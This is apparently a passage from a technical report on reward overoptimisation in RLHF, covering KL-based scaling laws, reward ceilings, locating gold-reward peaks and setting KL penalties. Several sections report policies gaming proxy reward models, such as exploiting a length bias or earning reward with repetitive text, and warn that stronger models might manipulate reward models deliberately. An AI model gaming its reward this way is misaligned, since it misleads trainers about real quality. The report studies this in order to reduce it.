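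The method works only at low KL. An estimate of KL from n reweighted samples cannot exceed log n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples, and it becomes unreliable before that, when a handful of responses carry nearly all the weight. Within the first few nats, though, the method shows whether the ideal curve is straight and how far a run falls below it. On a safety task and a summarisation task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO stayed well below the ideal curve, as did GRPO, a related algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. A good part of these policies' KL therefore came from changes that brought little reward.

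### A ceiling on the reward gain

Bai and colleagues also guessed that the linear relation might be an upper bound on the reward at each value of KL. Mroueh proved a version of this two years later. It applies when the reward is sub-Gaussian under the initial policy, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution. The exact condition is that for every number t,

log of the average of exp( t · (r − μ) ) ≤ t² σ² / 2

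where the average is over the initial policy's responses. Any policy with a finite KL divergence from the initial one then satisfies

reward gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

The proof uses a standard inequality: for any function of the response, its average under π is at most KL(π ‖ π₀) plus the log of the average of its exponential under π₀. Taking t · (r − μ) as the function gives t · gain ≤ KL + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every positive t, and the right side is smallest at t = √(2 · KL)/σ, where it equals the ceiling, σ√(2 · KL).

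The proof doesn't depend on how the policy was produced, so the same ceiling applies to PPO, best-of-n sampling and any future algorithm. Mroueh points out that a policy can exceed it only if rewards under the initial policy have a different distribution. With somewhat heavier tails (he treats a class called sub-gamma), the ceiling gains an extra term proportional to KL, and with much heavier tails there may be no useful ceiling at all, a danger this report returns to later.

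In the theorem, σ is any number that makes the condition true, and even the smallest such number can be much larger than the standard deviation a trainer would measure. For example, if a pass/fail reward is 1 on 1% of the initial policy's responses and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is 0.10, but the smallest σ that satisfies the condition is 0.33. A policy can produce only passing responses at a KL of 4.6 nats, which raises the average reward by 0.99. At that KL, using the standard deviation as σ would wrongly limit the gain to 0.30, while the correct limit is just over 0.99. Rewards that are rare at the start therefore tend to curve upward when plotted against √KL.

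So Anthropic's guess is partly right. A straight line in √KL does cap the reward, but the line a run follows is not that cap. A run with a poor correlation follows a line of lower slope, and it could later turn upward and still stay under the cap.

For rewards between 0 and some maximum R_max, there is a simpler version, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive from Pinsker's inequality: the gain is at most R_max · √(KL/2). Beyond 2 nats this ceiling is higher than R_max and no longer constrains anything. Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic anyway, since most reward models end in a linear layer whose output has no limit. (With a limit on response length there are only finitely many responses, so some maximum always exists. It may just be absurdly high.)

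He derives a second ceiling from the rewards of the trained policy. If those are also sub-Gaussian, with their own constant σ_π, the gain is at most σ_π · √(2 · KL(π₀ ‖ π)), with the divergence in the opposite direction. The lower of the two ceilings applies. When the trained policy's responses all score about the same, σ_π is small, and the second ceiling can be the lower one if the reversed divergence isn't too large.

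A ceiling for gold reward needs one more ingredient, the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give every possible response an independent Gaussian gold reward and let the policy learn about these rewards only from M pairwise comparisons. The gold gain then cannot exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that make sense for a given prompt. The KL part has the same proof as before. For the other part, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about any response outside them the policy has learned nothing, so its expected reward is just the mean. The best the policy can do is pick the top one of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows like σ · √(2 · log N). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the second term takes over at 13.3 nats,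 and further KL buys no gold reward.

Their experiments come closest to a recent replication of the square-root law. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter model, had a 70-billion-parameter reward model compare them in pairs, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of those comparisons. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. It held for best-of-n and for policies reweighted by exp(r/λ), with and without label noise. However, the tests concentrate on how the gain depends on M, and neither optimisation method involves an RL run. The theory also leaves out generalisation. In their model, a comparison gives no information about responses it doesn't include, but a reward model is meant to score responses that no labeller has seen. The good fit is therefore a little surprising, and the 13.3 nats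 should not be taken as a limit for real training.

### Where proxy reward leaves the line

Gao and colleagues found proxy reward harder to fit than gold reward. Their plots look roughly straight, like Anthropic's, but the RL curves bend at low KL, and a few runs with very small reward models or very little data deviate from the trend. The best-of-n curves are slightly concave, enough that a straight line through the origin fits badly. When the researchers fitted their gold-reward formulas to the low-KL part of each proxy curve, the formulas consistently underestimated proxy reward at higher KL. At high KL, proxy reward for both methods seemed to grow roughly linearly with √KL.

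These findings are consistent with each other if the curves bend early and straighten later. A formula fitted to the early bend would then predict too much curvature at higher KL. A straight line extended from the first few nats would miss the bend and have the wrong slope afterward. The researchers left the shape of the proxy curves as an open question.

For best-of-n, one can at least calculate how expected reward would grow with KL divergence if rewards were Gaussian. The expected maximum of n normal draws is known, and the formula from the previous section gives the KL divergence.

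| n | KL (nats) | Ceiling, σ · √(2 · KL) | Expected best score above the mean | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62σ | 0.56σ | 91% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67σ | 1.54σ | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ | 94% |

With Gaussian rewards, best-of-n stays a few per cent below the ceiling and slowly approaches it as n grows, so the curve against √KL is very slightly convex. The measured curves, however, were slightly concave. The most likely reason is that the proxy scores of good responses are closer together than they would be under a normal distribution, perhaps because many prompts have answers that are hard to improve on. That would also lower the slope of the RL curve as the policy reaches those scores.

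These curves all follow a method as its KL increases. Plots of the final points of separate training runs are noisier. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with a new algorithm by plotting each run's final proxy reward on held-out prompts against its KL divergence from the supervised model, varying the penalty coefficient to get a range of KL values. Runs with higher KL didn't consistently have higher reward, which the paper attributes to noise in training. One run per coefficient is therefore too few to establish a slope.

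### Predicting a run from the line

The first use Bai and colleagues proposed is to predict how much a policy must change to reach a given reward. If reward rises by s points per unit of √KL, a gain of G points requires a KL divergence of (G/s)² nats. When s is 0.5, a 3-point gain requires 36 nats and a 6-point gain requires 144.

They also suggested using a small model to predict how a large one's reward will grow during RL. If the lines are parallel, a trainer can run RL on a small policy to get the slope, measure the large policy's reward before any RL, and draw a line with the same slope from that starting point. This would save an expensive run. RLHF can also substitute for size. At a slope of 0.5, a small policy that starts 2 points behind a larger one reaches the larger one's starting reward after 16 nats. The researchers used the slopes to explain why RLHF brought such large effective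 gains in model size.

The evidence for parallel lines is weak, however. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model, and the larger one gained less gold reward between its start and its peak. The gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both, which suggests that the larger policy also gained less proxy reward and that its line was flatter. They tested only two policy sizes, so this is not decisive either. But a flatter line is what one would expect if a larger model's responses are more uniformly good and their scores vary less.

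Second, the line gives the reward at a given KL but not the KL a run will reach. In the same experiments, the larger policy had moved less after the same number of training steps. If a trainer had used the small model's slope and final KL to estimate the larger policy's reward, both values would have made the estimate too high. These results apply only to proxy reward.

Bai and colleagues also hoped that predictable curves would help detect unexpected behaviour during training. Later theory makes this more concrete. A trainer can measure σ for each prompt from a few dozen initial responses, take the root mean square over prompts, divide the reward gain by it, and plot the result against √(2 · KL). The root mean square is the right average because a policy that is optimal for a single λ has a larger KL on prompts with a wider spread of rewards. A perfectly efficient policy with Gaussian rewards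 has a slope of 1 on this plot, and real runs should have a lower slope. If the slope rises above 1, the policy has reached scores more extreme than a normal distribution allows. These may be real improvements that were rare at the start, as in the pass/fail example, or errors in the reward model, so some responses are worth reading. If the slope declines, the policy has either used up the spread of rewards or begun to change in ways that don't increase reward, and the current spread of scores will distinguish the two.

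### New skills or a selection of old behaviours?

RLHF might teach a model new skills, or it might only select for a subset of what the model could already do. Bai and colleagues concede that this distinction may be ill-defined. Their most ambitious proposal is to make it precise by counting any change as selection if it happens while reward stays linear in √KL.

In their work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues drew N responses from the initial policy and plotted the average reward of the best k against a divergence of log(N/k). This procedure only selects among the initial policy's responses, and its results also follow the square-root pattern. If RL produces the same curve, perhaps it changes the policy in much the same way.

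The criterion fails in both directions, though. In the two-response example, the curve bends away from the line even though the only change is that one existing response becomes more common and the other less common. With the rare pass/fail reward, the curve bends upward, also through selection alone. Conversely, the Gaussian line stays straight to 50 nats and beyond, where getting the same distribution by discarding draws from the initial policy would take at least 10²¹ draws for each one kept. A behaviour that rare exists in the initial policy only in a formal sense. Whether the curve is straight depends on how the rewards are distributed, which has little to do with whether a skill is new.

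Sampling is a more direct test. If a behaviour turns up among a million responses from the initial policy, training has made an existing behaviour more common. If it doesn't turn up, the result is harder to interpret, because a million draws reach only about 13.8 nats, well short of where many RL runs end. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) addresses a later form of the question by contrasting learning from task rewards with distribution sharpening, in which training only makes a model more confident in the responses it already favours. Each has its own objective, so researchers can train a model on each and compare the results instead of inferring the answer from the shape of a curve.

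## Finding where true quality peaks

Proxy reward can keep rising with √KL long after people stop liking the results, so a trainer can't tell when to stop by plotting it alone. Finding that point requires plotting gold reward against √KL too. Gao and colleagues measured gold reward at enough points to fit formulas that give the location of its peak.

### The synthetic experiment

InstructGPT's reward model supplied the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They left out the KL penalty because it had widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The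 gold scores have a variance of one.

The gold score for a single question can fall and then rise again as n grows, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions. One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which has a gold score of 0.55.

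The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, even though the sponge is the right answer. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is this kind of gap between the gold labels and what people want, and their curves don't measure it.

### The two curves and their peaks

With d = √KL, the gold reward R follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

where α describes the initial climb and β how quickly the gains wear off. Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the reward model. No theory stands behind the formulas: the researchers tried several and kept the ones that fitted.

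The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, and for RL it is α − β − β log d, which gives:

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1), or β times d |
| d where gold reward is back at zero | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(A chart of predicted best-of-n maxima in the paper has a caption that gives α/(2β) as the maximum score. That is a slip, since α/(2β) is the location of the maximum.)

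In an RL run with α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are illustrative values rather than fitted ones, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The reward there is 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79. Stopping at 10 nats gives 1.71, about 95% of the maximum.

The 95% figure doesn't depend on α and β. If x is the distance as a fraction of the distance at the peak, the RL formula becomes R = R_peak · x(1 − log x), and the best-of-n formula becomes R = R_peak · x(2 − x). Runs that fit the same formula therefore have the same shape around their peaks.

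| KL relative to the peak | Share of peak gold reward, RL | Share of peak gold reward, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

The quality curve is flat near its peak, so a trainer can miss the peak by a factor of two in KL and lose little. Overshooting by a factor of four is much worse than undershooting by the same factor, so it is better to stop early when in doubt.

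### How well the formulas hold up

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted results Gao and colleagues had not yet collected. They chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the curve continued as predicted when they ran n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is a real test but a short one, since it extends the data by 30% on a √KL axis. They tested the RL formula by fitting it to the low-KL part of each curve and extrapolating, but they had already seen the whole curves when they chose the formula.

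The RL formula can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. If gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the formula with α = 1 and β = 0.4 exceeds the ceiling σ · √(2 · KL) below about 0.13 nats. The researchers knew of this problem and tried two alternatives. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. A power law, d · (α − βd^γ), needs a third coefficient, and the best fits made γ small. With γ = 1, the power law is the best-of-n formula. As γ shrinks, d^γ approaches 1 + γ log d, which gives the form of the RL formula.

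Far beyond the peak, both formulas have gold reward falling without limit. Nobody should take that literally either.

### What moves the peak

A larger reward model moves the peak to a higher KL. For RL, Gao and colleagues could use a single α for all reward model sizes, with a β that falls smoothly as the model grows, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Small changes in β move the peak a long way because, for a fixed α, the KL at the peak grows exponentially with 1/β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7 nats to 20 and raises its gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79. At β = 0.3, the peak is at 106 nats, with a gold reward of 3.09. For best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly with size. A trainer who has fitted the coefficients for a few small reward models can therefore estimate the peak for a larger one.

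Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In its mildest form, the proxy reward is simply the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, gold reward receives a fixed share of every gain in proxy reward:

share = variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

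If the noise has a quarter of the variance of gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.8 points of gold reward, however far training goes. Noise of this kind makes gold reward climb more slowly, which would show up in α, but it never produces a peak.

Gold reward peaks only if its relation to proxy reward changes during optimization. Suppose longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data. The reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. The researchers attribute most of β to such failures, which is consistent with β being smaller for larger reward models. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the scaling laws may break down for models that can.

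More data helps too, although the coefficients change less regularly with data than with reward-model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. New comparisons helped more than extra passes over the same ones. Reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684 and no change in gold reward, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655 and substantially better gold reward. The researchers suspected that test loss alone determines how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before gold reward starts to fall, regardless of the reward model's size and the amount of data, but they found only weak evidence for this.

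The 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL. This is surprising, because one would expect a stronger policy to find the reward model's errors sooner. If the result holds more widely, a trainer can locate the peak with a small policy and stop training a large one at the same KL, provided both use the same reward model. The evidence comes from only two policy sizes, though the pattern was similar with a second, much larger proxy reward model.

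### Repeated rounds

Instead of stopping at the peak, a trainer can pause, collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues use their RL formula to estimate what this gains. Split a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k. If each round follows the formula from its own starting point, it adds (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

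R(d) = d · (α − β log d + β log k)

Covering the same distance d in k rounds gains βd log k over a single run. In the example, one run to 20 nats yields 1.79. Two rounds covering the same distance each have a length of 2.24, or 5 nats, and yield 1.52, for a total of 3.04.

This prediction looks too optimistic, and it rests on strong assumptions. α and β must stay the same in every round, and the distances must add up, so each round has to continue in the direction of the last. But a new reward model is supposed to correct the old one's errors, which changes the direction. The formula also lets the gain grow without limit as k increases. If there are many short rounds, they all take place close to d = 0, where the RL formula's slope is wrong. In the example with normally distributed gold rewards, the predicted gain exceeds the ceiling from 13 rounds on. The researchers expect the result to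 hold only up to some maximum k, which they leave to future work to determine.

Bai and colleagues trained new reward models and policies roughly every week for about five weeks. In each round, they had crowdworkers compare responses from the latest policies, added these comparisons to the earlier ones, and retrained the reward models and policies. They trained a new policy each time instead of continuing with the old one, so Gao's sum of short rounds doesn't describe the procedure. The benefit presumably comes from training the reward model on the kind of response a trained policy writes.

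A controlled experiment by Bai and colleagues supports this. They trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each, keeping all else equal. The first used only comparisons from the start of the project, while the second took a third from the start, a third from best-of-n sampling and a third from RL policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second. Later rounds get harder, however. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of the early comparisons, 70% of those from best-of-n and 67% of those from RL policies. This decline counts against the assumption that α and β stay constant.

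### Locating the peak with human comparisons

Outside a synthetic experiment, a trainer has no gold model, so the direct alternative is to save the policy at several values of KL and pay people to compare the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained a separate policy for each penalty coefficient, which takes a lot of compute. Training their 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days. Saving snapshots from a single run takes less.

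The curve in "Learning to summarize from human feedback" comes from an early version of its reward model, and the peak would be elsewhere with another reward. The paper shows this by using best-of-n sampling to optimise both its reward models and ROUGE, an automatic score that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a much lower level.

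ROUGE also shows the risk of replacing human judges with an automatic metric. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between the supervised model's summaries, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a policy trained with human feedback. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of those comparisons. An automatic judge therefore has to be tested on responses from the trained policy. Length can mislead people as well as metrics, since the trained policies wrote longer summaries and controlling for length lowered their win rate by about 5 percentage points.

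Human win rates can be converted to the reward model's scale. If people prefer a snapshot to the initial policy with probability p, the implied reward gain is roughly log(p/(1 − p)), although averaging over prompts distorts it a little. Bai and colleagues used this relation with Elo ratings, where one point of reward corresponds to 174 Elo points. Their policies improved during training, but not by the amounts the reward model predicted.

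With such gains in hand, a trainer can estimate the peak before reaching it. Dividing the RL formula by d gives

R/d = α − β log d

so a plot of R/d against log d should be a straight line, with β as its downward slope. Suppose people prefer the 2-nat snapshot to the initial policy 77.2% of the time and the 8-nat snapshot 83.9% of the time. The gains are 1.22 and 1.65, the line through them gives α = 1 and β = 0.4, and the predicted peak is at 20 nats.

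This estimate is sensitive to sampling error. With 700 comparisons, the second win rate has a standard error of 1.4 points. Shifting it by one standard error in either direction puts the predicted peak anywhere from 12 to 39 nats. More snapshots help, especially later ones. An error of this size loses little gold reward because the curve is flat near its peak. If the true peak is at 20 nats, stopping at 12 keeps 97% of the peak gold reward and stopping at 39 keeps 93%.

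The same flatness makes the exact peak very hard to locate. In the example, people would prefer the 20-nat snapshot to the 10-nat one only 52.2% of the time, and it would take about 2,100 direct comparisons to distinguish that rate from 50% at two standard errors. With a difference this small, the trainer may as well use the earlier snapshot.

True quality can also peak at different distances from the initial policy for different kinds of prompt. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found policies that answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice to seek professional help. On prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, the policy's proxy reward was already at the upper end of the scores in the comparison data, but on ordinary requests for help it was well inside the range. They concluded that the policy was over-optimised for harmlessness and probably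 still under-optimised for helpfulness, which an average over both kinds of prompt would have hidden. A trainer can compare the policy's scores with those in the comparison data separately for each kind of prompt, without collecting new human judgements.

### A second reward model as judge

Because snapshot comparisons are slow and expensive, Bai and colleagues also used the split-data test mentioned earlier, which trains a policy against one reward model and scores its responses with a second, trained on the other half of the comparisons. They ran it for seven policy sizes, with second reward models of seven sizes. In every case the second model's scores eventually fell behind the first's, though larger reward models were more robust.

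The point where the two reward models' scores diverge doesn't mark the peak of true quality, since in Gao's curves gold reward lags behind proxy reward long before it starts to fall. The second reward model also shares many of the first one's errors, so it isn't a gold model. Both learned from the same crowdworkers and started from the same kind of language model. If the crowdworkers overrate confident answers, both halves of the data will have that bias.

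Errors shared by the two reward models can make this test overstate the real gain. Suppose the first reward model's score is the sum of gold reward, an error that both models share, and an error of its own, all independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Optimisation divides any gain in proportion to the variances, so half of it is gold reward, a quarter is shared error and a quarter is the first model's own error. The second model's score then rises by 75% of the gain, although only 50% is real. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that correlated failures make the test inconclusive.

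Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task, from overoptimisation, in which it gets better at a proxy task that doesn't quite match the intended one. Splitting the data detects overfitting but can miss overoptimisation. The test is still worth running, because a clear gap between the scores means that some of the proxy reward is not real. Agreement between the scores is much weaker evidence that the reward is real. The test also errs towards caution, because each reward model is trained on only half the comparisons, and one trained on all of them should withstand somewhat more optimisation.

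### Peaks without a reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model altogether. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reverses the formula for the optimal policy, π* ∝ π₀ · exp(r/λ). Any policy π is optimal for the reward λ · log(π/π₀), up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

−log σ( λ · log[π(w | x)/π₀(w | x)] − λ · log[π(l | x)/π₀(l | x)] )

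where w is the preferred response, l is the rejected one and σ is the logistic function. Training needs only a fixed set of comparisons, with no RL and no samples from the policy.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for a peak in true quality under DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven values of λ. They measured gold reward as the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to the dataset's own.

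Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With loose constraints, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the data. Gao's RL formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, which has the shape of Gao's best-of-n formula, did about as well. The experiment supports a peak on the √KL axis but, unsurprisingly, doesn't establish which formula is right, since a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3 points with 256 test prompts.

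Model size mattered more than in Gao's experiment. The smallest model moved much further from the initial policy and overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The two results are compatible because the policy in these methods also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

The peak has a different cause in DPO. The loss depends only on responses in the dataset and does not constrain how much probability goes to the rest. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. If the initial policy is uniform, any policy that gives the first two responses equal probability minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives them 10% each and puts 80% on the third, which no labeller has seen.

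Trainers can't find the peak from the usual training statistics either. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy at ranking pairs was closely related to win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but it disappeared within each model size. Anyone using these methods therefore has to sample from the checkpoints and have a person or a model judge the samples.

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) repeated Gao's design for PPO on a small scale with open models, using a policy and a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters each and a gold model of 6.7 billion. Over 15 epochs and three random seeds, gold reward again rose and then fell as KL grew. The paper didn't fit Gao's formulas, so it confirms the shape of the curve but not the coefficients. Its main aim was to reduce the decline, which it did by giving the proxy three output heads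 and using the lowest score as the reward. This method worked about as well as using three separate reward models. Because it changes how gold reward falls, a peak measured with one reward model no longer applies once the trainer changes how the scores are combined.

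## Setting the penalty coefficient

A trainer who knows roughly where gold reward peaks still has to make a run end near that point. One way is to choose the penalty coefficient λ so that, beyond that point, the added KL penalty outweighs any further gain in proxy reward.

### The optimum, and λ as a slope

For a single prompt, training maximises the average reward minus λ · KL(π ‖ π₀). The best policy is the initial one reweighted by exp(r/λ), as Lambert derives in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook:

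π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀ · exp(r/λ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives r = λ · log(π*/π₀) + λ · log Z. Put this in place of r in the objective, and the terms in π₀ cancel:

average r − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the trained policy, and the last KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and any other policy scores lower by exactly λ times its KL divergence from π*. In the two-response example with λ = 0.455, Z is 5 and the best achievable value is 0.73. The initial policy's divergence from π* is 0.51, so it scores 0.455 × 0.51 = 0.23 lower, at 0.50.

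Since no policy does better than π* on the penalised objective, every policy π satisfies

reward of π ≤ reward of π* + λ · [ KL(π ‖ π₀) − KL(π* ‖ π₀) ]

On a plot of proxy reward against KL (not its square root), the right side is a straight line of slope λ through the point for π*. No policy lies above this line, so it is tangent to the reward–KL frontier, and λ is the frontier's slope at the point where training converges. In the example, raising A's probability from 0.90 to 0.91 increases reward by 0.01 and KL by 0.0225 nats. The ratio is 0.44 per nat, slightly below λ, as expected just past the optimum.

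With Gaussian rewards the frontier has a slope of σ / √(2 · KL). Setting this equal to λ gives the KL found earlier:

KL = σ² / (2λ²)

| λ, with σ = 1 | KL at the optimum (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.03 | 556 | 33 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

Halving λ quadruples the KL. Doubling the spread of the reward does the same, so a value of λ means little without the scale of the reward. The last rows are unrealistic because no reward model's scores stay Gaussian a thousand standard deviations out, and a run with λ = 0.001 ends for some other reason long before the penalty balances the reward.

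The total penalty is half the gain in every row. This holds for any run whose proxy reward is linear in √KL, whatever the slope, so comparing the penalty with the gain is a quick way to check whether λ is limiting the policy. If the penalty is only a twentieth of the gain so far, λ is not the limit, and the result will depend on the learning rate and the number of steps.

The formula also gives a first guess for λ. If the trainer wants to stop near 20 nats and the scores of the initial policy's responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, λ should be about 1/√40, or 0.16. Real policies gain less reward per nat than the ideal one, so at that value they will settle below 20 nats.

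### Published values

Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a variance of 1 over the initial policy's responses, so their coefficients are easier to interpret than most. They used λ = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Part of the reward variance comes from differences between prompts, so σ for a single prompt is below 1 and the KL values in the table are too high for their runs. Even so, a penalty with λ = 0.03 can't have determined where training stopped. Their summaries had at most 75 tokens, so 556 nats would be at least 7.4 nats per token. The initial policy would have to give a typical token a probability of 1 in 1,600 or less, which is too low for readable summaries.

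With Anthropic's λ of 0.001, a KL divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by 0.1 points, a difference large enough to shift a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. The researchers thought a penalty this small might be unnecessary.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and plotted human ratings of the resulting policies, using those ratings as the gold reward. Ratings were poor at λ = 0 and λ = 2 and best around 0.01 and 0.02. At those two best values, a KL divergence of 100 nats subtracts 1 to 2 points from the reward. A reward gap of that size corresponds to a predicted preference of 73% to 88% for the higher-scoring response.

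A coefficient of 2 was too high because each nat of KL had to add at least two points of reward to be worthwhile. In the Gaussian case with σ = 1, the optimum would be only an eighth of a nat from the initial policy. It is less clear why 0.01 beat 0, since the Gaussian optimum at 0.01 is 5,000 nats away. Perhaps even a small penalty discourages changes that increase KL without increasing reward. Or the penalised runs may have moved less in the same number of steps.

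RL also made InstructGPT worse at some public language benchmarks, and a larger λ was an obvious remedy. OpenAI found another one more effective. It mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the RL stage and rewarded the policy for giving that text a high probability:

average r − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · (average log-probability of pretraining text)

where γ sets the weight of the new term. A likely reason is that the KL penalty covers only responses to the RL prompts. If no prompt resembles a benchmark question, the policy can change its behaviour on such questions at no cost, and raising λ mainly gives up reward on the prompts that are there. The two kinds of behaviour aren't independent, though. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL divergence on a new task's prompts predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. (They measured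 it in the opposite direction, from the initial policy to the trained one.) So a KL penalty should offer some protection against forgetting, but text from the tasks or the corpus one cares about protects them more directly. It didn't replace the penalty either: the sweep of λ used the pretraining mix throughout.

### Adjusting λ to reach a target

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same λ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the KL they wanted and let a controller change λ during training. After each batch the controller works as follows:

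1. Estimate the current KL divergence from the batch.
2. Compute the relative error, (KL − target) / target.
3. Clip the error to lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
4. Multiply λ by 1 + 0.1 × error.

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9. The relative error is 0.5, clipping reduces it to 0.2, and λ rises by 2%. At 6.6 nats the error is 0.1 and λ rises by 1%. λ can change by at most 2% per batch, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches. That is a small part of a run, which took about 2,000 batches in their style tasks.

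"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" set KL targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so these targets average 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. Because the targets apply to whole responses, using them for 500-token responses would mean a far smaller change per token.

With a fixed λ, the trainer chooses how much reward to subtract per nat of KL, and the final KL depends on how training goes. A controller instead adjusts λ during training to bring the KL to a target the trainer chooses. This suits a trainer who has estimated the KL at which gold reward peaks, because that estimate can serve as the target. If the policy has converged, the final λ is roughly the amount of proxy reward the policy would gain from one more nat of KL.

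The controller has a weakness at the start of a run, when KL is still zero and the error is at its lower limit. If KL stays well below the target for 50 batches, λ drops to 36% of its initial value, and KL must then be above the target for about 50 batches to restore it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a similar failure. With a controller that started at λ = 0.05, PPO's reward began to fall partway through training because the policy had moved so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but at a much higher KL.

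An adaptive controller does not guarantee that a run will meet its KL target. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control in its PPO runs, with initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4, but still had to discard runs that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats. In the researchers' experience, models from those runs tended to earn their reward by generating repetitive text.

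Controllers have since fallen out of use. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert notes that the widely used TRL library has deleted its controller, and that current practice is to use a small fixed coefficient or none. As an example of a fixed coefficient, he gives the 0.05 used in open-instruct, a public training codebase.

### In the reward or in the loss

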